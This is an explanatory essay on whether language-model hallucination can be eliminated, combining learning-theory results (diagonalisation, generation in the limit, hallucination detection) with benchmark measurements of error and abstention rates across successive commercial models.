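Experiments can show that one method of correction levels off, but not that every method must. Some researchers have tried to prove that hallucination will always remain, while others have proved that a learner can eliminate it under certain conditions. These results seem to conflict mainly because they rest on different definitions of an error and different assumptions about what feedback the learner gets on its errors.

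### A truth that contradicts every version

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns an answer to every question. A function $f$, the "ground truth", gives the one correct answer to each question. Training on correct pairs of questions and answers, one after another, produces a sequence of versions of the model. By their definition, the model hallucinates if every version gets at least one answer wrong. They ask whether some training procedure could eventually produce a version without errors for any computable $f$, meaning any $f$ that some program can calculate.

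Their proof that no procedure can do this uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose the questions are numbered from 0 and every answer is a whole number. Version 0 has had no training, version 1 has seen the right answer to question 0, version 2 has seen the answers to questions 0 and 1, and so on.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
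|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 |
| Version 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | **8** |
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Each right answer is one more than the bold number above it. Version 0 answers 0 to everything, so the right answer to question 0 is 1. Version 1 has learned this and answers 1 to everything, so the right answer to question 1 is 2. Version 2 has learned 1 and 2 and continues with 3, but the right answer is 4. Version 3 follows the doubling pattern in 1, 2, 4 and answers 8, but the right answer is 9. Each version has learned from all the earlier corrections but still gets the next question wrong.

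The argument covers every stage of training because each version of a model, including any produced by more training, has its own row, and the truth differs from each row in at least one place. To cover many models at once, Xu and colleagues put version $j$ of model $i$ in row $(i+j)(i+j+1)/2 + j$, which gives every version of every model a separate row. This row number is never smaller than $j$, so the $j$ answers that the version learned from are already fixed when the truth is defined to differ from that version.

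In the table, each version is also wrong about every later question. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen in general by choosing a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the versions up to that row. Every version then makes infinitely many errors.

The proof starts with a model and its training procedure, then defines the truth as whatever contradicts the model's answers. This truth is computable, so another program answers every question correctly. The theorem therefore rules out a model that would end up right whatever the truth was. It doesn't show that a model must be wrong about when composers died, because those dates don't depend on the model's answers.

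Xu and colleagues also prove a positive result in an appendix. If a program can list all the functions that might be the truth, some model will answer every possible question correctly after finitely many examples. The standard method is to use the first function on the list that fits every example so far. Each wrong function ahead of the right one disagrees with the truth on some question, and the example for that question eliminates it. However, the developer can't tell when the model has stopped making errors.

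Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. This is correct for a model that must answer every possible question, since no program can answer some of them, such as those in Turing's lecture. It is also correct for tasks that need more computation than the model can do. To illustrate such a task, they asked five models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, to list every string of a given length made of the letters "a" and "b". The number of strings doubles with each added letter, so a model whose computing time grows more slowly must eventually fail. All five failed at length seven, but listing 128 short strings is well within these models' limits, so the theorem doesn't explain the failures.

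They add that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. But the outside source must contain the actual answers. A calculator isn't enough, because a model with a calculator is still a program, and there is some other ground truth that the combined program gets wrong.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

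Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They construct a single truth on which every possible language model makes infinitely many errors. No program can compute this truth, since that program would be a model without errors. They object, however, that the number of questions a model gets wrong matters less than how often people ask those questions.

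Suppose users ask question 0 half of the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, and in general question $i$ with probability $1/2^{i+1}$. A model that is wrong about every question from number $m$ onwards then errs with probability

$$\sum_{i=m}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^{i+1}} = \frac{1}{2^m}.$$

This is about 0.1% of questions for $m = 10$, about one in a million for $m = 20$, and about one in a billion for $m = 30$. If the pattern in the earlier table continues, version $m$ is wrong about exactly these questions, so each round of correction halves the error rate, which tends to zero even though every version is wrong about infinitely many questions.

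Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, some training method can make the probability of error as small as one likes, whatever the truth is and however often users ask each question. The proof assumes that the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the users' questions and that every training answer is acceptable. Their result concerns typical questions, whereas Xu and colleagues' theorem concerns all possible questions.

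The program in the proof memorises every training question with its answer and returns an empty reply to anything else. Most of the probability belongs to a finite number of fairly short questions, so a large enough training set will contain nearly all the questions that users ask.

A "large enough" set of training examples can be enormous. With an alphabet of 27 characters, and 99.5% of questions at most 20 characters long, the formula in the proof requires about $10^{34}$ examples to be 99% sure of an error rate below 1%. Suzuki and colleagues point out that real models don't need this many, because the formula assumes nothing about how language works. But they also prove that without such assumptions, the data any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the questions.

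Their result shows that the diagonal argument doesn't create an error floor above zero for typical questions, but not that a developer could collect enough data to reach zero. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the data would have to include almost every fact users ask about, and by then the bound for calibrated models would be close to zero too.

### Whether abstention avoids the theorem

Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in OpenAI's September 2025 announcement of their work that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". In the same post they accepted that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions are unanswerable.

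Xu and colleagues' formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless the function $f$, which gives the only correct output for each question, gives that reply. They require a model to answer everything correctly, while Kalai and colleagues require only that it assert nothing false.

Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argue that a useful model must at some point answer a question outside its training data, and that the diagonal argument then applies to that answer. In the table, version 3 could decline question 3, but if it answers 8, the true answer could be 9. If anything could be true, a model's answer is guaranteed to be correct only when it repeats one the model has seen.

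OpenAI's reply holds when there are limits on what could be true. For instance, a sum has only one right answer, even if the model has never seen it. Kalai and colleagues' program with a database and a calculator relies on such limits. A model can therefore avoid hallucinating if it answers only when it has seen the answer or knows a rule that determines it. The theorems don't establish how many questions such a model could answer, and models trained with rewards for abstaining still gave many wrong answers.

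### Learning from correct examples alone

To decline at the right times, a model has to tell true statements from false ones, but pretraining text has no labels marking the false ones. In 1967, Mark Gold began the study of what a learner can work out from correct examples alone, and Dana Angluin extended it in 1980. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) adapted Gold and Angluin's framework to models that generate text.

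The framework is a game between a learner and an opponent. A "language" is any set of strings, such as the set of all true statements. The opponent secretly picks a language from a possibly infinite list that the learner knows. The opponent then shows the learner the strings of that language one at a time, in any order, and must eventually show them all. After each string, the learner guesses the language, and nobody tells it whether it is right. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

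Gold proved that for some lists of candidates no learner can always succeed. In a simplified version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, the strings are integers, and the candidates are "all integers", "0 and above", "−1 and above", "−2 and above" and so on. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and continues upwards. If the learner never guesses "0 and above", the opponent continues forever, and the learner fails because that was the right guess. If the learner does guess it, the opponent shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and above", then shows −2 and repeats the process. If this goes on forever, the opponent shows every integer, so the right guess is "all integers", but the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses.

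Kleinberg and Mullainathan gave the learner an easier task than naming the language. It only has to produce a string from the language that the opponent hasn't shown yet. They proved that one algorithm eventually does this without error for every countable list of infinite languages. In the example, the learner can name any number larger than those it has seen, which is valid whichever candidate is right.

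For other lists, a learner can fail if it generates from the first language that contains all the examples. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain why in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. If that language is larger than the true one, correct examples never rule it out, and the learner keeps producing false statements from it.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), by the same three researchers, summarises the successful algorithm. At each step, the algorithm forms a sequence of languages that contain every example so far, each a subset of all those before it. After $n$ steps, it generates from the last language in this sequence that is among the first $n$ on the list. Once the learner has seen enough examples, the true language joins the sequence permanently. Every language after it in the sequence is a subset of it, so the algorithm produces only true statements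 from then on.

This learner stops making errors without receiving a correction. It avoids the bound for calibrated models because it doesn't try to match how often statements occur in the training text. But there is no way to know when the errors have stopped. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can say in advance how many different examples are enough, but their theorem for infinite lists gives no such number. The algorithm also refers back to every example it has seen, which a neural network can't do. Researchers have since studied learners with less memory, as in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026).

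Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their result to prompts, where the learner has to complete a given text so that the whole is valid. Any valid completion is enough, so a learner could complete "The composer died in" with the name of a city, which doesn't help someone who wants the year.

### Breadth and examples of errors

In the number game, a learner that always names a larger number never makes a mistake. But if the truth is "all integers", it never names a new negative number. It could name −1 before seeing it, but that would be a mistake if the truth were "0 and above". Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this a tension between validity and breadth, and ask whether every algorithm has to give up one for the other.

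*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) studies generation with breadth, in which a learner eventually produces every true statement and no false ones. Kalavasis and colleagues also studied this problem, and according to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024), they settled it for a large family of language models. Generating with breadth is harder than generating valid strings, and in some cases as hard as identifying the language, because a learner that succeeds has in effect worked out which language is the true one. Where identification is impossible, a learner must leave out some truths or keep stating some falsehoods.

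Examples of errors remove this obstacle. Suppose the opponent shows every possible string, correctly labelled "true" or "false". The learner can use the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong language, including one that is too large, misclassifies some string, and the label on that string eliminates it. In the number game, the label "false" on −1 eliminates "all integers". The learner therefore identifies the true language on any countable list and can then generate all of its strings without error.

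### Detecting hallucinations

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) use the same game to ask whether a program can detect a model's errors. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

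The theorems prove that a detector exists for a list of languages exactly when a learner can identify them. A learner that has identified the true language can check the model's statements for one outside it. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify the language by presenting each candidate on the list to the detector as if it were a model's output. The examples eliminate candidates that lack some true statement, and the detector eliminates those that contain a false one. The first candidate to pass both tests is the true language.

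The number game shows how a detector fails. Take a model that can produce every integer. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports hallucinations, as it must if the truth is "0 and above". The opponent then shows −1 and waits for the next report, and so on. Eventually every integer turns out to be true, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector has reported it infinitely many times. (Karbasi and colleagues' own example of an impossible case, the multiples of each whole number, is mistaken, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the language. Their theorem doesn't depend on it.)

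Detection becomes possible for every countable list when errors are correctly labelled. The detector reports hallucinations once it receives a statement labelled "false" that the model would produce. Any falsehood the model produces eventually appears with its label. The published proof also compares the model with the true statements, so it would wrongly report hallucinations in a model that only leaves some of them out. Checking only the false statements fixes this.

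A detector's result is final only when it reports a hallucination. If it has found nothing, the model may be free of errors, or its errors may not have come up yet. Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for methods such as RLHF. That support is limited because the proof assumes correct labels, and raters often approve wrong answers. The researchers leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

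### How much checking is enough

Theorems about the limit don't specify how much feedback a learner needs. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) studied that question in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*. Their learner receives random examples of valid text and can ask an "oracle" whether a text is invalid. For formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, the compiler could serve as the oracle. Given a family of possible models, the learner has to match the best one that never produces invalid text, while almost never producing any itself.

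If the learner has to return a member of the family, it may need exponentially many questions to the oracle. For example, suppose each model in the family outputs "0" half of the time and a number unique to that model the rest of the time. All the examples are "0", and only one of the other numbers is valid. With a million candidates, the learner would need about half a million questions on average to find the valid one. A learner that may return a model outside the family can return one that always outputs "0". Hanneke and colleagues prove that with this freedom, the number of questions grows only polynomially. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) identifies cases where even fewer questions are enough, such as when the rule that separates valid from invalid text comes from a family with a low Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension.

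Hanneke and colleagues also point out that a learner can never be certain that a model produces nothing invalid. Even to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, one needs about three million random checks without a failure. The checks must also be reliable, and although a compiler can reliably check the syntax of formulas, there is no comparable tool for checking biographies.

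*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2025) proves that a learner without an oracle can end up choosing a model that is always wrong, even if it has only two models to choose from and all its training data is true. Suppose the data is entirely about composers, while one model writes only about rivers and the other only about mountains. Suppose also that one model writes only true statements and the other only false ones. The data fits equally well whichever model is the truthful one, so for any rule the learner uses to choose, there is a case in which it picks the model that is always wrong.

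Wu and colleagues then prove a stronger version in which the training data covers both subjects. Half of the examples come from a subject where everything its model writes is true. The other half are isolated truths from a second subject, where practically everything its model writes is false. If there are enough isolated truths, the training data probably never repeats one, and the two subjects look alike to the learner. For any amount of training data, there is a case of this kind in which the learner has more than a one-in-three chance of picking the second subject's model.

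A single piece of feedback would solve either problem. The first model is either always right or always wrong, so the learner could find out which by asking whether one of its statements is true. It could not find this out from true examples alone, however many it had.

Without feedback, a learner needs some prior knowledge about which kinds of statement could be true. It could avoid errors by repeating its training data, but then it would never say anything new. Wu and colleagues prove that it can do better if the true statements follow a rule from a known family with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and the learner does not have to choose from a fixed set of models.

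Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no such rule, and feedback on errors is less useful for them too. Telling a model that a composer did not die in 1871 rules out only that year. The proofs with labelled errors avoid this problem by assuming that every statement eventually receives its own label, but no developer can label every statement.

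## How far measured error rates have fallen

The theorems don't determine how often a commercial model is wrong, so its error rate has to be measured by testing. The AA-Omniscience test is useful for tracking error rates over time because it reports correct and false answers separately. Its questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software. Models answer them from memory, without web search.

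In November 2025, the best model that Jackson and colleagues tested, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on their index of correct minus wrong answers. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same benchmark.

### Successive models on AA-Omniscience

The index is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so any two of the published figures give the third. GPT-5.5, for example, had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, so it answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate gives the same figure, since 86% of the 43% it did not answer correctly is 37%.

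The table covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. The wrong-answer shares and the figures marked ≈, ≤ or ≥ are calculated from rounded results and may be off by a point or more.

| Results from | Model (effort) | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
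| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | ≈36% | 48% | 31% |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 1 | 56% | ≈91% | 40% |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 1 | ≈46% | 36% | 20% |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 1 | 61% | ≈62% | 24% |
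| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1 | ≤62% | 51% | ≥19% |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67% | ≈73% | 24% |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | ≈69% | 22% |
| Late 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1.1 | ≤66% | ≤53% | ≤18% |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | ≈59% | 11% | 5% |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | ≤48% | 4% | 2–4% |

The limits come from the published rankings. For instance, Argon was not among the three models with the highest index on version 1.1, so its index was at most 46. Since its hallucination rate was 4%, its accuracy was at most about 48%.

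Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and colleagues work, replaced the original benchmark with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the number of questions from 6,000 to 3,000, removing those that no longer separated the models and the 600 it had made public. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

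Correcting the questions matters for measuring an error floor. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point, so even a perfect model would appear to make mistakes.

### When the measures disagree

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 49% to 37%. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to a larger proportion of the questions it failed to answer correctly, but it made fewer false statements in total because it failed on only 43% of questions, compared with 61% for GPT-5. Its answers were also more reliable, since about 39% of them were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5.

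GPT-5.5's accuracy was the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) attributes most of the model's improvement over GPT-5.4 to greater knowledge and only a little to fewer hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer far more often. Per hundred questions, GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 therefore scores higher if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses more than about two-thirds of a point.

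TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a 91% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A high rate like this is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. If a model with that rate answers half of all questions correctly, about 46% of its responses are wrong.

The measures diverge in another way for Anthropic's models. From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from about 46% to 67%, but the share of questions answered wrongly also rose, from 20% to 24%. Fable 5.1 gave more wrong answers to the same questions because it attempted many more of them, although a slightly smaller share of its attempts were wrong (26%, compared with 30%).

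GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by guessing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for the previous model to 51% for Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose modestly. The lower hallucination rate alone would have removed about 45% of the wrong answers.

### What Gemini's low rates cost in answers

The clearest evidence that a developer can suppress false statements comes from Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rarely declined a question. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives it an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, close to the later figures in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, its successor, had almost the same accuracy but gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Abstentions and partial answers rose from about 4% to 23%.

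Gemini 3.1 lost about one correct answer for every eighteen wrong ones it withheld, a much better ratio than most of the abstention experiments achieved. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 check its answers for consistency, it lost about one correct answer for every four wrong ones it withheld. Gemini 3.1 may have learned new facts that made up for correct answers it now withheld, so its true ratio could be less favourable.

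Error rates fell further with Gemini 4 Carbon, which answered about 59% of the version 1.1 questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. About 7% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 42% for Gemini 3 Pro on the older questions. The change of questions can't easily explain a difference this large, since most models did worse on the new ones.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. If its accuracy was 48%, the highest its ranking allows, it answered about 2% of the questions wrongly and gave no full answer to the other 50%. Argon would then have given at least 10 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and at most about 2.5 fewer wrong ones. It would be the better choice only for someone who considers an error more than four times as bad as a missing answer.

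Argon's lower hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that its answers are more reliable than Carbon's. If Argon's accuracy was below about 34%, a larger share of its answers would be wrong than of Carbon's, because its few errors would be spread over fewer answers. The rates also don't show whether Argon withheld correct answers or had less knowledge to begin with.

On the first version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, with only about a billion parameters, so a low rate is not impressive by itself. Carbon's low rate is more notable because the model also answered most of the questions correctly.

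These results suggest that language models don't have to keep asserting falsehoods at the rates of 2025, but they don't show that any model has stopped entirely. Even a 2% error rate on the version 1.1 questions means about 60 false answers.

### Newer models that made more errors

Error rates haven't fallen with every release. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini compared them with the older o1 on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about public figures.

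| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate as OpenAI reports it | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

If both published figures are shares of all questions, OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the wrong-answer share from earlier sections, and the model declined most of the remaining questions. Per hundred questions, o3 would then have given 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true and more false ones. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

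Reinforcement learning that gives no credit for abstaining could have caused this pattern, since it made Gao and colleagues' small model stop abstaining altogether. But o1 was also a reasoning model, and we can't tell from the scores alone what OpenAI changed between the two.

In 2026, the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported that Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus 4 model's, although it led Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index. Opus 5 had more knowledge than Opus 4.7 but guessed more often when it lacked the answer.

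The size of this increase is uncertain. Artificial Analysis later listed Opus 5 with an accuracy of 61% and an index of 37, which implies a rate of about 62%. The company had changed the language model that grades the answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna, and the two results may also come from different effort settings. At 61% accuracy, the difference between the two rates amounts to nearly 5% of all questions. A change of grader could therefore also account for some of the apparent rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1.

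Developers' announcements also need careful reading when they give only a percentage reduction in false claims. A 50% reduction could mean that the error rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. It could also mean that the new model writes shorter answers, as happened in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Readers need the starting rate, the number of claims per answer and the kind of question to know how much has changed.

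### Web search and the HalluHard results

Many products let a model search the web before it answers. A model that finds a page on the composer no longer has to guess when he died.

However, search helps only if the model looks for the right thing. In Jackson and colleagues' example, a programmer asks about "MCP", the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard for connecting models to other software. A model without that background might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get irrelevant results. Knowledge in the weights therefore remains useful even when search supplies the details.

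The model also has to use the documents it finds. When Wei and colleagues gave relevant documents to a Llama model they had not yet trained, it gave more correct answers and abstained less, but its share of wrong answers hardly changed.

*HalluHard*, a benchmark published in February 2026, tests models in conditions closer to ordinary use. Each of its 950 opening questions, including some about legal cases and medical guidelines, leads to a three-turn conversation. Models must cite sources for their factual claims, and the judging system looks up those sources to check whether they exist and support what the model wrote.

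The best system on HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had an error rate of about 30%. That is much higher than Carbon's wrong-answer share on AA-Omniscience, but Opus 4.5 is an older model and the two figures measure different things. HalluHard requires long answers with a supporting source for each claim, so a true statement with an unsuitable citation can count as an error.

Search reduced false references more than it reduced unsupported content. A search engine returns pages that exist, so a model that copies a reference from the results is unlikely to make one up. To support a claim, however, the model must also open the right page, find the relevant passage and report it accurately. It can fail at any of these steps, for example by relying on a short preview of the page or by adding a detail from memory to a sentence that otherwise comes from the source.

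A model using search might cite a real encyclopedia entry for the composer that gives only his birthplace, then add the wrong year of death, 1871, from memory. Search has removed the false reference but not the false date. The real citation may even make the error harder to notice, because a reader who sees that the entry is about the right person may not read far enough to find that the date is missing.

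In a conversation, one error can also lead to others. If the model gives the wrong year in its first answer, that year is part of the text it reads before writing the second. If the user then asks about the composer's last works, the model may attribute a piece from 1873 to somebody else. Searching again could correct the year, but only if the model checks a date it has already stated as fact.

### What a test without errors can show

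None of these models comes close to a perfect score, but one may on some future test. To see what that would establish, suppose a model has a true error rate of $p$ and answers $n$ questions, chosen independently from those users ask. The probability that it makes no errors is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The largest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, or about −3. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

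$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to tests of different sizes and to a service that answers a billion questions a day.

| Questions without an error | Error rate still plausible | Wrong answers per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 500,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

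A perfect score on all 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience version 1.1 would therefore be compatible with a true error rate as high as 0.1%. A single error would raise that limit to about 0.16%. The rate on everyday questions might well be lower, because the test's questions are unusually difficult, but the test couldn't establish this.

The rule works only if the questions are independent. Asking 100 questions in 30 wordings each produces 3,000 answers, but a model that knows those 100 facts may get all of them right and still be wrong about others. The result is then better evidence of how consistently the model answers those 100 questions than of its error rate on other questions.

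The judge also has to recognise errors. If it misses half of them, a test with no detected errors is consistent with an error rate as high as about $6/n$, instead of $3/n$. If it wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct answers, even a perfect model would have a measured error rate of 0.5%.

### Small risks in long answers

AA-Omniscience asks for one short fact at a time, but people often ask for reports, summaries and advice. If an answer contains $m$ claims and each has an independent probability $q$ of being false, the probability that at least one is false is

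$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

| Risk per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

A model that is right 99% of the time on single facts will usually make at least one mistake in a report with 100 claims. For 95% of such reports to contain no errors, the error rate per claim has to be below about 0.051%, or one in 1,950. By the rule of three, a developer would need to check about 5,800 independent claims without finding an error to be confident that a model meets this standard.

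The formula probably overstates how many reports contain an error, because errors tend to cluster. If a model confuses two composers, it may get the dates, the birthplace and the list of works wrong in the same answer. Suppose the risk per claim is 1% and false claims always come in groups of ten. A 100-claim report still contains one false claim on average, but only about one report in ten contains any.

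Some newer benchmarks account for this effect when they grade whole documents. Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on long professional documents, with 1,275 criteria in total. Its main score counts only attempts that meet every criterion for the task. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would pass about half of its attempts.

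Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 legal tasks, is stricter about false statements. In version 1.1, judges check each piece of work against the task's source documents, and work with a material hallucination receives no credit even if it meets every other requirement. This suits legal work, where one invented precedent can make an otherwise good brief unusable.

### Why these trends don't isolate fine-tuning

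A new model usually differs from the last one in many ways. It may be larger, be pretrained on more data, reason for longer and be fine-tuned differently. When its error rate on a benchmark is lower, the difference reflects the combined effect of these changes.

AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so web search can't affect its results. It also tests the same model at different effort settings, which vary the amount of reasoning, and results differ little between the highest settings. Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 60% at its second-highest setting and 61% at its highest, while its share of wrong answers fell from 25% to 24%. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the index at high effort and 43 at the higher setting, xhigh. More reasoning at the top of the range therefore does little for recall, but these results don't show how much the models gain from reasoning compared with not reasoning.

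A model's size seems to affect its knowledge more than its caution. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tended to be more accurate, but not always more reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than some larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, because it had a hallucination rate of only 51%. So size alone is unlikely to explain the low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models.

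Developers can also train models for a particular benchmark. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of their original questions to help developers make models more factual, but developers could also train on those questions. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models on public and private questions. The average difference was only 0.2 points and the models ranked in nearly the same order, so there was no sign that they had memorised the public questions. But a model may still have learned when to decline this style of question without being equally cautious in a long conversation.

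The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest to isolating the effect of training a model to decline to answer. Accuracy hardly changed while wrong answers fell by almost half, as one would expect if the training reward penalised errors more than abstentions. A hidden consistency check before each answer could produce a similar result without changing the weights.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to fine-tune copies of one pretrained model in different ways and test them with the same amount of reasoning and no search. Wei and colleagues did this with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Outside testers usually have access only to the finished versions of the leading commercial models, so they can measure how often these models are wrong but not how much of the improvement came from correction.
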